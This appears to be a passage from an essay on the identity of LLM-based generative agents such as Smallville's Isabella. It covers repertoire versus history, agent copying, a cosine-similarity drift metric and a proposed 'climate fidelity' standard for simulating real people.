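### Repertoire and history

A natural compromise is that the model supplies a range of possible characters, and the scaffold supplies the history that turns one of them into Isabella. This fits much of the evidence. Agents with the same personas behave differently on different models, and agents take on some of one another's behaviour when they exchange memories.

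However, the two contributions are hard to separate because the model also writes the history. In Smallville, it rates how important each event is, draws conclusions from events and plans the next day. Suppose two models start with the same description of Isabella. One writes that she is proud of the party, and the other that the party exhausted her. By the following week, the models are working from different histories as well as different repertoires. Kang and colleagues avoided this problem by writing the memories themselves, so their experiment can't show how much model-written histories would diverge.

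*Identity from the Outside* allows for this by dividing an observed identity into six parts: the generating machinery, a person's dispositions, their memory, the present context, events with lasting consequences, and the way experience changes the person. The compromise does not account for the last part. For example, two people can go through the same quarrel and remember the same words, but only one of them becomes more cautious.

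The compromise also can't explain what happened to Paul. The model could play him and the history described him, but a few lines of code determined that he was the one speaking, by putting his description in the right place on every turn.

### The same character tomorrow

It is even harder to say what would make Isabella the same character from one day to the next. A continuous record may not be enough, because software can copy a record. Alisch and colleagues regularly copied their agents and gave the personality tests to the copies, so the originals had no record of the tests. At the moment of copying, an agent and its copy have the same persona, memories and model. An hour later their memories differ, and the only reason to call one of them the original character is that it is still in the town.

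Another approach is to measure how much a character changes. *SPASM* (2026), a system for generating long dialogues, repeatedly asks a simulated person about their concerns, emotions and motivation, and compares each answer with the first:

drift = 1 − cosine similarity(current answer, first answer)

This measure is useful for catching a character who forgets who they are mid-conversation. Over longer periods, though, characters score better if they never change. If Isabella became less interested in parties after nobody came to one, her score would get worse, even though the change would make her more believable.

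*Identity from the Outside* proposes a better standard for long-term simulations of real people, called climate fidelity. The best clone is one "that diverges from the original as the original would have diverged from itself". A simulation should match the range of ways in which the person might respond. It doesn't have to predict exactly what they will say next year, because small accidents could have taken them in several directions.

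Nobody can observe that whole range, because each person lives only one version of next year. But researchers could approximate it by simulating many people through the same period, then interviewing the real people again at the end and checking whether their answers fall within the predicted ranges about as often as they should. Isabella isn't based on a real person who could be interviewed, so it is up to her creators to decide whether her new interest in Shakespeare was growth or a fault.
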